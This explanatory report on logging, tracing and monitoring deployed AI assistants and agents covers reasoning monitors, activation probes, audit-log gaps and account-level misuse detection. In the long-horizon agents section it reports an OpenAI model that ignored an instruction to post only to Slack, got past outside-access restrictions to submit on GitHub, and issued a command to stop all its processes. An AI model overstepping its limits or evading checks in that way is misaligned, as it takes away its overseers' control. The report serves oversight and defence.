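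Anthropic studied agents built by its customers using a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API. It had no reliable way to link separate requests into sessions, so it analysed each call separately, with the system prompt and conversation history available at that moment. Claude classified the calls, nearly half of which were for software engineering. About 80% seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible. A human seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, with the share falling from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

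The second source was Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product, where the company could follow whole sessions. The median turn, meaning the time Claude worked before stopping, lasted about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let Claude act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users had moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in.

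None of those patterns would be visible in the API sample. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic could also count the users, about 235,000.

The API percentages need some caution. Anthropic's manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share with human involvement may be lower. But a human can also intervene where the API doesn't show it. If the insurer's assistant requests a £450 refund and an employee approves it in the payment system, the provider might see only a model ordering a large payment. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the financial trades in its sample took place, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests.

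Sampling by call also gives more weight to long tasks. A coding agent that makes 200 tool calls is 200 times as likely to appear as an assistant that makes one call to issue a refund. The figures therefore describe the volume of agent activity rather than the typical agent.

### Reasoning text and internal activations

Many models produce intermediate reasoning before they answer. A monitor could search this reasoning for signs of trouble, such as a plan to promise the customer whatever will end the conversation. Deployers who rent a model rarely get the full text. OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens a call used and charges for them, but it doesn't return the reasoning in readable form. OpenAI customers with zero data retention receive an encrypted version that they can send back in later calls. Anthropic lets developers request a summary of the reasoning.

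An insurer that can't see a model's raw reasoning might tell the model to write its reasoning into an ordinary field before each refund. Anthropic lists requests for a running log of the model's reasoning among the common causes of refusals, and it charges for these refusals even when they produce no output. Requests for a short explanation or a list of actions taken are acceptable. Companies that host open-weight models have more freedom. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how software that serves its gpt-oss models can return the raw reasoning.

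OpenAI's API has sometimes omitted reasoning summaries. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a reply apparently from its staff calls this expected behaviour for o3, an older model, particularly when a request includes tools. A monitor that relied on summaries could therefore have had none for some of the calls that moved money. The reply also mentions an improved system for GPT-5 models, so this evidence about a 2025 service may not apply to current ones.

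Even a complete record of a model's reasoning may leave out something that influenced the answer. A reviewer can treat a suspicious passage as a reason to look closer, but can't conclude that a reply is sound because the reasoning looks innocent.

*Activations* are the numbers inside the model while it processes text, and a *probe* is a small classifier that reads them instead of the model's written output. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article about the release of Claude Opus 5 in 2026, a probe reads the activations on every request and passes anything it flags to a second model, which judges the input and output. Probes evidently take little enough compute for Anthropic to run them on all of this traffic. The second check suggests that Anthropic doesn't treat a probe's flag as sufficient evidence, and the company acknowledges that its safeguards still block some legitimate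 requests. These details don't show how many violations the probe misses, and an insurer that rents the model can't measure that because it never receives the activations.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI held the records of all three layers of ChatGPT when it released an update in April 2025 that made its GPT-4o model *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that flattered users, and others that supported their doubts, fuelled their anger or urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

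Before the launch, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the launch process tracked it. The prepared tests looked good, and a small group of real users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI decided to go ahead because of the users' positive response.

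This evidence can mislead because people often like being agreed with. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained the model on, and it believes the combined changes weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. The trial then measured success partly with the same kind of rating. An insurer could make a similar mistake by judging its assistant on customer satisfaction, since a customer will probably give a high rating when the assistant confidently promises her a refund she isn't owed.

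The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday, about three days after the rollout began, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, try some versions with volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates. Announcements would help anyone reading old logs, because OpenAI had by then released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the name "GPT-4o" alone would not identify which version produced a reply.

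### Anthropic's three infrastructure faults

In August and September 2025, some of Anthropic's models gave worse answers because of faults in the systems that ran them.

| Fault | Start | Effect | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix released on 4 September; complete on all platforms by 18 September |
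| An error corrupted the output | 25 August | Stray characters or broken code from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Change reversed on 2 September |
| A compiler bug affected the choice of tokens | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, possible for Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Change reversed on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The first fault sent ordinary requests to servers set up for very long inputs. It grew much worse after 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers misrouted more requests. About 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some of them got a long run of poor answers, because follow-up messages tended to return to the same server.

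The second fault could put Thai or Chinese characters into the middle of an English reply. The third came from a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. This bug stayed hidden until Anthropic removed an earlier workaround. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. It did not start investigating until late August, about three weeks after the first fault appeared. Its tests had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also had no clear way to connect complaints with its recent changes, so it did not immediately link the spike on 29 August to that day's traffic change.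 Privacy controls made the investigation harder by limiting when engineers could read users' conversations.

Such a fault can be too small to notice in the daily total. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of the insurer's 300,000 daily calls normally produce a bad answer, and that the rate rises to 2% for calls sent to the wrong server. A normal day has about 3,000 bad answers, and chance alone typically moves that number by about 55. If 0.8% of calls go to the wrong server, those 2,400 calls add only 24 bad answers, too few to notice even with a perfect count. But if each record included the group of servers that answered, an analyst could examine those calls separately and find 48 bad answers instead of the expected 24, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

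The insurer doesn't have that field. Its log would have contained the right model name, a normal stop reason and a plausible answer. But the insurer could have caught the stray characters with a simple check of the output. Anthropic later added tests for unexpected characters to its release process and developed tests that better separate working systems from broken ones. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service and build better tools for investigating user reports without sacrificing privacy.

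An insurer can do a smaller version of this by sending the model the same questions every hour and scoring its answers against the correct ones. Because the questions stay the same, a drop in the score can't come from a change in what customers ask. A test through the full chat assistant could also fail because of the document search or a filter, so the insurer should send the questions directly to the model with a fixed prompt and fixed passages.

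## Recording the application layer

Suppose an insurer's customers are getting bad answers, but the test questions it sends directly to the model every hour still get good ones. The fault is then probably in the application. To find it, the insurer needs a record of every step between a customer's message and the reply, and a way to tell which steps belong to the same request.

### How a trace joins the steps

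A trace connects the steps with a shared identifier. When a message arrives, the application generates this identifier at random and passes it to the document search, the refund tool and every other component that handles the message. Each component writes the identifier in its own log, so one search finds all the steps. Each step also has its own identifier, a start time, an end time and the identifier of its *parent*, the step that started it.

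The table shows a trace of the request from the customer who cancelled her travel cover and wanted £180 back. Times are in seconds after her message arrived, and all the details are illustrative.

| Step | Parent | Start | End | Main contents of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | None | 0.00 | 4.80 | Account code, conversation identifier, customer's message |
| 2. Prompt assembly | 1 | 0.02 | 0.40 | System prompt version, passages added |
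| 3. Document search | 2 | 0.04 | 0.36 | Search query; identifier and date of each document returned |
| 4. First model call | 1 | 0.40 | 2.10 | Input; the model's request for a £180 refund |
| 5. Permission check | 1 | 2.10 | 2.15 | Policy's owner, amount, version of the refund rules, decision |
| 6. Refund | 1 | 2.15 | 3.05 | Amount paid, payment reference, result |
| 7. Second model call | 1 | 3.05 | 4.60 | Input, including the refund result; draft reply |
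| 8. Reply | 1 | 4.60 | 4.80 | Filter's decision, text on the customer's screen |

The two model calls also have the fields of the model layer, such as the model version and the stop reason.

A step's parent isn't always the step before it. The document search ran as part of prompt assembly, so its parent is step 2. The permission check came after the first model call, but the application started both, so both have step 1 as their parent. The times help explain slow responses. The model calls took 3.25 of the 4.8 seconds, so a faster document search would hardly shorten the customer's wait.

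The times can also mislead, because each machine uses its own clock. If the payment server's clock ran a tenth of a second slow, the refund would appear to start at 2.05 seconds, before the check that allowed it. The refund record should therefore include the permission check's identifier, so that readers can tell the order without relying on the clocks.

An older payment system might have no field for the shared code. Its refunds could still be matched to conversations by policy number and time, but this is unreliable when the tool issues two refunds on the same policy within a minute.

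### A missing permission check

If the record of step 5 is missing, the trace still contains the model's request for £180, the payment and the reply, all of which look normal. An investigator can establish that this payment broke neither rule by looking up who owns the policy and confirming that £180 is below the £200 limit.

But she can't establish whether any software checked those facts before the payment went out. If an update had disconnected the permission check the day before, the trace would look the same, and the next payment could be £450 on a stranger's policy. The check might also have run normally but failed to write its record. The insurer could remove most of this doubt by having the refund tool pay only when it receives the identifier of a successful check. A daily search could then find any payment without one, which would be a fault.

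A whole trace can be missing too. To save money, companies often keep only a sample of their traces, which is fine for measuring speed. But if the insurer kept one in ten, a single unauthorised refund would have a 90% chance of going unrecorded. The insurer could instead sample ordinary questions and keep every trace in which a tool moved money or opened a customer's file. Its software would have to wait until the end of each request before discarding a trace, because the model might ask for a refund at any point.

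### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides a common format for traces and other operating data. It calls each step in a trace a *span* and each detail of a step an *attribute*. Its conventions for generative AI specify names for both, so one company's software can read another's records.

The table matches the main operations to the insurer's trace, using OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and, for the first row, its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

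| Operation | Step in the insurer's trace | Recorded by default, where available | Recorded only if the deployer opts in |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | 1. Request | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier | Messages |
| `retrieval` | 3. Document search | Identifier of the data source | Query, documents returned |
| `chat` | 4 and 7. Model calls | Provider, model requested, model that answered, token counts, stop reason | System prompt, input, output |
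| `execute_tool` | 6. Refund | Tool's name, identifier of the tool request | Arguments, result |

The other operations include creating an agent and running a workflow, but none covers permission checks, prompt assembly or the reply filter. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* allows custom names, so the insurer could add an operation called "permission_check", but other companies' software wouldn't recognise it. If the insurer installs standard tracing and adds nothing, it may get good records of the model calls but no record of the permission check, which protects its money.

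The application itself may also have to link the messages in a conversation. Under the conventions, tracing software should add a conversation identifier when one is readily available, and developers who manage their own conversation history can add one themselves. Without an identifier, a customer's three messages could be recorded as three unrelated traces.

The conventions have the status "Development", so they can still change. For example, the name of the attribute for input tokens used to contain "prompt_tokens" and now contains "input_tokens". A chart that uses the old name could drop to zero after an upgrade, even if usage hasn't changed. Software built on version 1.36.0 or earlier is supposed to keep its old names unless the deployer opts in to the new ones, so two parts of one application may use different names for the same thing.

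OpenTelemetry has since moved the conventions to a separate repository, and older copies are still online. According to the software vendor TrueFoundry, the new repository also labels them "Development". The insurer should record which version each component uses and keep a list that matches the names across versions.

The defaults matter more than the names. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* demonstrates tracing with the coding assistant VS Code Copilot. By default, the trace includes details such as model names, token counts and durations, but no prompt text or tool arguments. With the same defaults, the insurer's trace would show that a document search and a refund took place, but not which documents the search returned or whether the refund was £180 or £450.

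Under the conventions, operators who opt in should record at least an identifier and a relevance score for each document, but they don't have to record a date. If the old and current travel terms had the same identifier, the insurer would have to add the date to tell them apart.

### Full text, redacted text or metadata

Recording the full text makes investigations easiest, because a reviewer who has the passages and the reply can see whether the model misread the current terms or accurately repeated old ones. But the text also includes whatever customers type, and people writing to an insurer mention illnesses, deaths and bank details.

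OpenTelemetry leaves text out by default because of its sensitivity and size. Size wouldn't be much of a problem for the insurer. If each call took 20 kilobytes, 300,000 calls a day would take up 6 gigabytes, or about 2.2 terabytes a year. But some tracing tools limit the size of each record, so the text may not fit in the trace.

*Metadata* means facts about an event, such as its time, type and size. Keeping only metadata avoids storing most of the sensitive text, but it can't settle a dispute about wording. If a customer complains that the assistant promised her 60 days, a record that the reply was 85 tokens long won't show whether it did. A few well-chosen facts can still be very useful, as the payment log is for the £450 refund.

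As a compromise, software can redact the text before storing it, removing names, policy numbers and other personal details. Redaction can remove too little, since a phrase like "the only vet in our village" may identify a customer as surely as her name. It can also remove too much. If the software replaces every policy number with "[REMOVED]", nobody can tell that two £150 refunds were made on the same policy. Replacing each number with its own consistent code would preserve that connection, but anyone with the list of codes could recover the policy numbers.

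GitLab, which makes a software development platform, has a written rule in *LLM logging* that engineers working on its language-model features must not log user inputs or complete prompts containing user data "unless explicitly permitted". On GitLab's public website, a switch that can apply to individual users controls whether sensitive fields are logged. Customers who run their own copy of GitLab have a setting for the whole installation. When logging of sensitive data is off, the software still records the event, but with only the obligatory fields.

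This arrangement suits a company that mainly uses its logs to fix errors, because an engineer can often find the failing component without reading the prompt. The insurer also needs the text of the assistant's replies, in case a customer disputes what the assistant promised her.

The insurer could keep that text separately from the trace, which OpenTelemetry recommends for live systems where volume or sensitive data is a concern. The trace contains a reference to the text, and the text has its own access controls. An engineer investigating slow searches could then use the trace without being able to read about anyone's illness. The last version of the conventions before the move didn't specify a format for the reference, so the insurer may have to define one.

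According to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, Microsoft deliberately leaves the text of prompts to its Copilot assistant, and of the assistant's responses, out of the main audit log for Microsoft 365, its office software. Investigators get the text through a separate compliance tool.

Even metadata can create legal risks. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports the law firm Redgrave's concern that the other side in a lawsuit could demand files that records show Copilot opened while preparing an answer, even if it opened them only briefly. An insurer that logs every document its search returns should expect similar requests.

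### What the application layer reveals

The records become useful when the insurer compares them with something else, such as its rules or another system's records. Five comparisons would find most of the problems that arise at this layer:

- *Wrong documents*: Compare the date of each document the search returned with the date of the wording in force.
- *Excess permissions*: Compare the files the search opened with the files the customer may see. If the search can open every customer's file, it might return a stranger's file that the model never mentions. The reply would look harmless, and only the search record would reveal the access.
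- *Altered instructions*: Compare the live system prompt with the last approved version. A fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from the text, makes this quick because changing even a comma gives a different code. It won't detect instructions that someone has hidden in a document, so the passages need a check of their own.
- *Failed filters*: Compare the number of replies with the number of completed filter checks. A filter that times out may let a reply through, so the log needs separate values for "passed", "blocked" and "did not run".
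- *Unauthorised actions*: Compare each payment with its permission check and, above £200, with its human approval.

Developers don't necessarily log the information that such comparisons need. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, examined 85 machine-learning projects on GitHub. All showed some attention to principles such as fairness and privacy, but their developers generally did not log related measures. The study covers machine learning in general, so it gives only indirect evidence about chat assistants. Still, it suggests that the insurer should write down its audit requirements instead of expecting developers to meet them unprompted.

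### The Microsoft 365 Copilot gap

A search of the log can't find an event that the system never recorded. When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise a company file, Microsoft's audit log should record that Copilot opened the file on her behalf. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security-training company, noticed that Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents without the expected entry appearing in the log.

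In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman describes finding the gap by accident while testing a product that used the audit log. He then found that a user could also cause the gap deliberately, so a dishonest employee could read confidential files without leaving the usual record.

Korman reported the problem to Microsoft, which rated it "important", a level below "critical". On 2 August the company told him a full fix would arrive on 17 August. It declined to issue a CVE, an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, because customers would receive the fix automatically. On 14 August it said it had no plans to inform customers.

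Korman strongly disagreed with that decision. A company's log from before 18 August might still be incomplete despite the fix, and some companies use such logs in court or to meet legal requirements. He also says Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

Most of what is known about Microsoft's response comes from Korman. The evidence for the fix is stronger, because Office 365 for IT Pros tested it independently by asking Copilot to summarise a document, and the audit record listed the files. Korman reasonably believes that the problem was widespread, since he came across it by accident, but nobody has published a count of the affected logs.

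*Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, notes that there were no reports of direct harm. This is only slightly reassuring, since a company would normally use the audit log to discover that someone had read files they should not have.

Logs of changes to agents in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, have also had gaps. Datadog Security Labs, the research group of a company that sells monitoring software, found that changing some agent settings produced no log event, although Microsoft's documentation listed those changes as logged.

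The insurer therefore shouldn't rely on a supplier's documentation as proof that its log is complete. A script could ask the assistant about a test document every day, in several wordings, and check that the document appears in the log each time. The wording should vary because Copilot's gap affected only some requests. The insurer could also compare the traces with the document store's own access log. If the store recorded 400 openings in an hour and the traces contained 396, someone would need to account for the other four.

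### Agents that work for hours

Complete records of individual steps still aren't enough when an agent works for a long time without supervision. Suppose the insurer adds an agent that works through a backlog of claims overnight. It changes a customer's bank details, reopens a settled claim and pays £190. Employees take each of these steps every day, and a permission check would allow them all. But the combined result is a payment to a new bank account for a claim that was already settled, and somebody should review that sequence before the money goes out.

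A check that considers only the payment will miss what makes it suspicious, because that information is in the earlier steps. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) argues that most existing authorisation systems have this weakness because they judge each request independently. It proposes checks that depend on what has happened earlier in the session. For example, an agent that had read confidential material could lose its usual permission to send messages outside the company. Tallam, who works at the company Kamiwaza, tested the central part of the design but did not evaluate the full system on a live agent benchmark. The criticism of single-request checks is convincing without that evaluation, but it is still needed to show whether the proposed solution works.

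OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one task, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The public benchmark asked participants to submit results on GitHub, and the model did so despite restrictions on outside access. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries.

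Many safety controls block a forbidden action or ask the user to approve a sensitive one. OpenAI found that a model could pass such controls at every step and still reach an outcome that nobody would have approved. Its pre-deployment tests had missed these failures, so it paused internal access to the model.

OpenAI then used the failures to write new tests, and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that checks the whole *trajectory* (the series of actions so far) for signs that the model is bypassing a user's limit or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

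To test the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI itself rated all the missed ones as low severity. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model was allowed to stop, and only a timeout prevented it from running.

OpenAI doesn't report what share of unwanted actions the monitor caught or how many false alarms it raised, although it admits that the first version was deliberately cautious and interrupted some work unnecessarily. The model might also act differently in a rerun. The test is therefore some evidence that monitoring whole sequences helps, but the insurer can't tell from it how much to rely on such monitoring. OpenAI restored limited access and, by 20 July 2026, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in several weeks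 of use.

To monitor sequences, the insurer would need records that cover the whole task. The overnight agent should have one task identifier that lasts until morning, even if it starts a new trace for each claim. The record should begin with the original instruction and any limits, because a reviewer can't otherwise tell whether the agent exceeded them. It should also include every pause and the name of the person who allowed the work to continue.

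Tracing software commonly sends the record of a step only when that step ends. If the insurer represents a six-hour task as one long step containing shorter ones, the record of the long step won't arrive until the task is over. To intervene before then, a monitor has to read the records of the shorter steps as they finish.

Some of this monitoring can be simple. A running total of payments to each bank account would catch an agent that splits one large refund into several small ones. A rule could hold any payment made within 24 hours of a change of bank details. To catch an unusual combination of actions that no rule covers, a person or another model would need to review the trajectory more broadly.

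### The Medicare portal delay

Even a complete record helps only once somebody notices the problem. On 18 June 2026, an AI agent accessed a portal for Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. The access was discovered in August, and the government received notice on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

It took 44 to 74 days to discover the access, depending on which day in August the discovery was made, and another 10 to 40 days to notify the government. More than half of the delay came before discovery, and faster reporting could not have shortened that part.

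If the insurer took that long to discover a problem, its own trace might be the only remaining record, because a provider that deletes its logs after 30 days would have deleted a call from 18 June by 18 July. The insurer should record when an incident happened, when someone discovered it and when it notified anyone outside the company. With a single "incident date", it couldn't tell whether to improve its monitoring or its reporting.

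## Recording the user layer and acting on what it shows

Some incidents take weeks to discover because no single request looks wrong. To notice a series like the fourteen conversations about receipts and foreign hospitals, the insurer needs records it can combine over time by conversation, by account and sometimes across several accounts.

### From messages to linked accounts

The conversation identifier groups messages into one chat, but the insurer has to decide when a conversation ends, which affects every later count. If a customer asks about scans and then about receipts an hour later, she has had two conversations under a 30-minute inactivity limit but one under a two-hour limit. Changing the limit could change the number of flags per conversation even if customers behaved as before.

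The login service connects each conversation to an account. The account history can be brief, with the date of each conversation, a topic label and any flags, tool actions or reviewer decisions. It remains useful after the insurer has deleted the conversation text. Reviewers' decisions are easy to leave out, but recording them helps prevent repeated mistakes. If one employee established in March that an account belongs to a travel agent who helps elderly clients, the employee who reviews its next flag in June should know that.

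Some misuse involves several accounts. The insurer can link them through a shared bank account, device, phone number or address, or through similar requests that arrive at the same times. It should store each link as a separate entry, with its date and the evidence for it, rather than merge the accounts. Someone can then remove a mistaken link without working out which conversation belonged to whom.

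Links become less reliable when software follows them from one account to the next. Suppose a married couple, Anna and Ben, share a bank account. Their lodger, Carl, once logged in on Ben's tablet, and Carl's phone number used to belong to Dora. Software that merges every linked pair would put Anna and Dora in one group, though they have never met. The insurer could limit groups to accounts with a direct link, or require two independent kinds of evidence for each link.

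### Shared, multiple and wrongly linked accounts

If a family of four shares a login, all their flags add up in one history, and an innocent account can look suspicious. One person can also spread fourteen conversations across seven accounts, so that each history contains only two and none looks unusual. Linking accounts that seem to belong to the same person can reveal this, but a wrong link can make someone answer for a stranger's conduct. Looser linking rules catch more people who use several accounts but also create more wrong links.

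Theft can also obscure who is using a key. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's keys for AI services and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anyone who judged that traffic by its key alone would have blamed the company. Users can also share access deliberately. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports that a US advisory claimed premium subscriptions bought in bulk were shared across teams.

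Identity checks help with some of this. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises deployers to make users register and log in, and adds that requiring a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* reports that Anthropic asks some of its own users for a government identity document. The insurer already knows its policyholders' names and bank details. But these checks only establish who opened an account, and someone else may be using it.

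The insurer can estimate how often its links are wrong by having staff check 200 linked pairs against policy documents and ask the customers where doubt remains. If 30 were wrong, the insurer would have good reason not to restrict anyone because of a link alone.

### Identifiers for the provider

Because all the insurer's customers share one key, the provider can't follow one customer across conversations or restrict only that customer. A deployer can partly solve this by sending a *pseudonymous identifier*, a code that stands for one user without naming her. OpenAI recommends, but doesn't require, sending one in its `safety_identifier` field. It tells deployers to *hash* the username or email address, which means putting it through a formula that always turns the same text into the same code. For visitors who haven't logged in, the deployer can send a session identifier, but a visitor who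 starts a new session will then look like a new person.

Hashing email addresses doesn't fully hide who the users are, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for matches. The insurer could mix a secret key into the hash, or assign random codes and keep the list linking codes to users private. Either way, each user's code has to stay the same, because changing it every month would split that user's history.

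OpenAI's *Safety checks* warns that identifiers don't carry over between its APIs or sessions. If the insurer sent identifiers with its text chats but forgot to include them in its voice service, OpenAI could not connect a customer's calls with her messages.

Anthropic may use its `user_id` field to help detect abuse. The field should contain an opaque code and no name, email address or phone number. Anthropic's *Create User Profile* describes a beta feature with more optional fields, including a user's country, account status, sign-up date, hashed email address and real name. A profile can also represent a company to which the deployer resells access, so one identifier may cover many people. The insurer needs to send only enough for the provider to tell its customers apart.

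Some deployers reach models through an intermediary, which has to pass on the user identifier. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a setting that forwards it to providers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenRouter's *User tracking* warns that requests without an identifier share one identity, so a block triggered by one person can affect the deployer's whole account.

The same risk exists when a deployer calls OpenAI directly. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an entire organisation can temporarily lose access to certain models because of suspicious activity if it sends no identifiers. If it sends them, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. An organisation can appeal if it needs access back before a seven-day period ends.

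When OpenAI sees suspicious biological or chemical activity, it may first delay a reply while it runs more checks. If it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the user's identifier, and it says it can't currently unblock one. It also expects the deployer to stop a blocked user from opening a new account. If the insurer used one identifier for a shared family login, a teenager's questions about nerve agents could permanently cut off his parents. The insurer should therefore make sure that anyone who loses the chat assistant can still claim by phone. The whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations, even if it sends identifiers.

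With identifiers, the provider could group the 84 calls about receipts, but it still wouldn't have the claims that followed. If each insurer uses its own secret codes, a person who switches insurers will look like a new user to the provider.

### How much four flags prove

Suppose, for illustration, that one user in 10,000 is a misuser, and that a classifier puts a mild flag on 2% of ordinary users' conversations and 20% of misusers'. If an account has four flags in 20 conversations, how likely is it to belong to a misuser?

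Before anyone looks at the flags, the odds are 1 to 9,999. A flag is ten times as likely in a misuser's conversation as in an ordinary user's, so each flag multiplies the odds by 10. A conversation without a flag is slightly less likely to come from a misuser (80% against 98%), so it multiplies the odds by about 0.816. The whole history multiplies them by

(0.20 / 0.02)⁴ × (0.80 / 0.98)¹⁶ ≈ 10,000 × 0.0389 ≈ 389.

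The new odds are 389 to 9,999, a probability of about 3.7%.

Counting people gives the same answer. A million users with 20 conversations each would include 100 misusers. About 22 misusers and 561 ordinary users would have exactly four flags. Reviewing these 583 accounts makes sense because about one in 27 belongs to a misuser, compared with one in 10,000 among all users, but banning them all would shut out about 561 innocent people.

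| Flags in 20 conversations | Odds multiplied by | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 389 | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4,764 | 32% |
| 6 | 58,358 | 85% |

The probability rises so quickly because the calculation assumes that the flags are *independent*, meaning that for a given kind of user, one flag does not make another more likely. This assumption is often false. The mother of a chronically ill child may trigger the classifier every time she asks about hospital receipts, so her fourth flag adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

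Suppose 1% of ordinary users have an innocent reason of this kind and draw flags in 20% of their conversations. The others draw slightly fewer than before, so the ordinary average is still 2%. About 2,570 ordinary users would then have four flags, and the probability that a user with four flags is a misuser would fall from 3.7% to 0.8%. With six flags, it would fall from 85% to about 1%. The 9,999 ordinary users with an innocent reason draw flags at the same rate as the 100 misusers, so no number of flags could raise the probability above about 1%. The insurer would need another kind of evidence, such as the claims themselves.

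Many policyholders would never have 20 conversations. By the original calculation, the probability after one flag in five conversations is about one in 2,250.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers claimed to work for legitimate security companies testing defences, and their software divided each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate individually.

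The account-level evidence was mainly the pace and persistence of the work. At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second, which nobody could do by hand. Claude received large amounts of data and produced comparatively little text, which Anthropic took as a sign that it was analysing stolen information rather than explaining things to a person. The operation also resumed work across sessions over several days. This sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and over the next ten days Anthropic investigated the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it identified them.

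The pace is strong evidence of automation, but a company using an agent to test its own defences might work just as fast. To establish misuse, an investigator needs to know whether the targets had agreed to a test, and can't tell that from an account history. The conversations are unreliable evidence of the damage because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The victims' records are a better guide to what the attackers took.

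Outsiders can't use what Anthropic published to verify the accounts, the request rates, the link to China or its estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In a shorter summary, Anthropic first reported thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Nobody outside the company could have used the logs to find that mistake. Anthropic also saw only the attackers' use of Claude, so it may have missed work they did with other tools.

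Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, criticised the lack of *indicators of compromise* in Anthropic's account. These are details, such as the attackers' tools and computers, that other organisations can look for in their own logs. Without them, a company could not tell whether it had been a target. This criticism is the most serious because such details would also have let outsiders test the account.

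Other researchers doubted that AI had done so much. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports their view that agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input. It also reports a statement from China's Foreign Ministry that the country doesn't support hacking. The doubts about capability look weaker now that Anthropic's September 2026 report describes the same way of working among state services, criminals and lone individuals. The report is still the company's own account, but it names the malware used in one Russian espionage operation and has a section for indicators of compromise.

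Published cases also give a selective picture of misuse. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Attackers who left few traces or were never caught would not appear among them.

### Thousands of accounts extracting outputs

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies often do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms prohibit competitors from using Claude this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

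| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched its public product plans |

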